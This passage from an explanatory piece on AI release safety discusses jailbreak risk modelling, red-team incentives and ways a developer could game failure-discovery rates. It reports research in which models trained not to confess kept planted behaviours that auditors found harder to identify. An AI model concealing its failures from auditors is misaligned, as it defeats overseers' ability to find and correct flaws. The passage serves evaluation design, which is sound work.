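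Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They assume that the developer keeps testing after release and can fix a problem within a month. In one simulation with invented settings, the risk crossed the threshold three months after someone released a universal jailbreak. A fix that took a month would come too late if an attacker needed only a few answers to cause harm.

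To ensure that red teamers are at least as capable as the attackers, they advise the developer to pay large bonuses for success, hire people without shares in the company, and replace contractors who do much worse than their colleagues. Replacing weak contractors suits a cautious estimate of risk, but it makes results harder to compare over time because the team improves as its weakest members leave. The developer would need a reference model to separate that improvement from a change in the safeguards.

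### When a low rate becomes the goal

If a release depends on a low discovery rate, a developer can lower the rate without improving the model. Suppose good testers would find 36 failure modes in the old model and 24 in the new one. Testers who are half as productive would find 18 and 12. If the developer then merged every three failure modes into one, the counts would be 6 and 4. The new model's count would drop from 24 to 4, but the ratio between the models would still be 1.5. Using the old model as a reference therefore offers some protection against weak testers and merged failure modes, as long as the same testers and rules apply to both models.

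It offers less protection against a narrower scope. Suppose six of the old model's 36 failure modes involve web browsing, and 12 of the new model's 24 do. Leaving browsing out of the test would reduce the counts to 30 and 12 and raise the apparent improvement from 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold. Someone with no stake in the release should therefore set the scope before testing begins, and the developer should publish it with the result.

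Training can also make failures harder to find without removing them. The models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained not to confess still showed their planted behaviours, and the stronger training made those behaviours harder for the auditor to identify. A developer who repeatedly trained a model against the same auditors could accidentally teach it to conceal its failures, which would lower the discovery rate.

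A release rule could discourage weak searches by accepting a low count of new failures only if the testers also found enough planted flaws. If the requirement were 14 out of 20, a team that typically finds half of such flaws would pass about 6% of the time. An outside organisation would have to choose and plant the flaws, since a developer could otherwise meet the requirement by planting easy ones.
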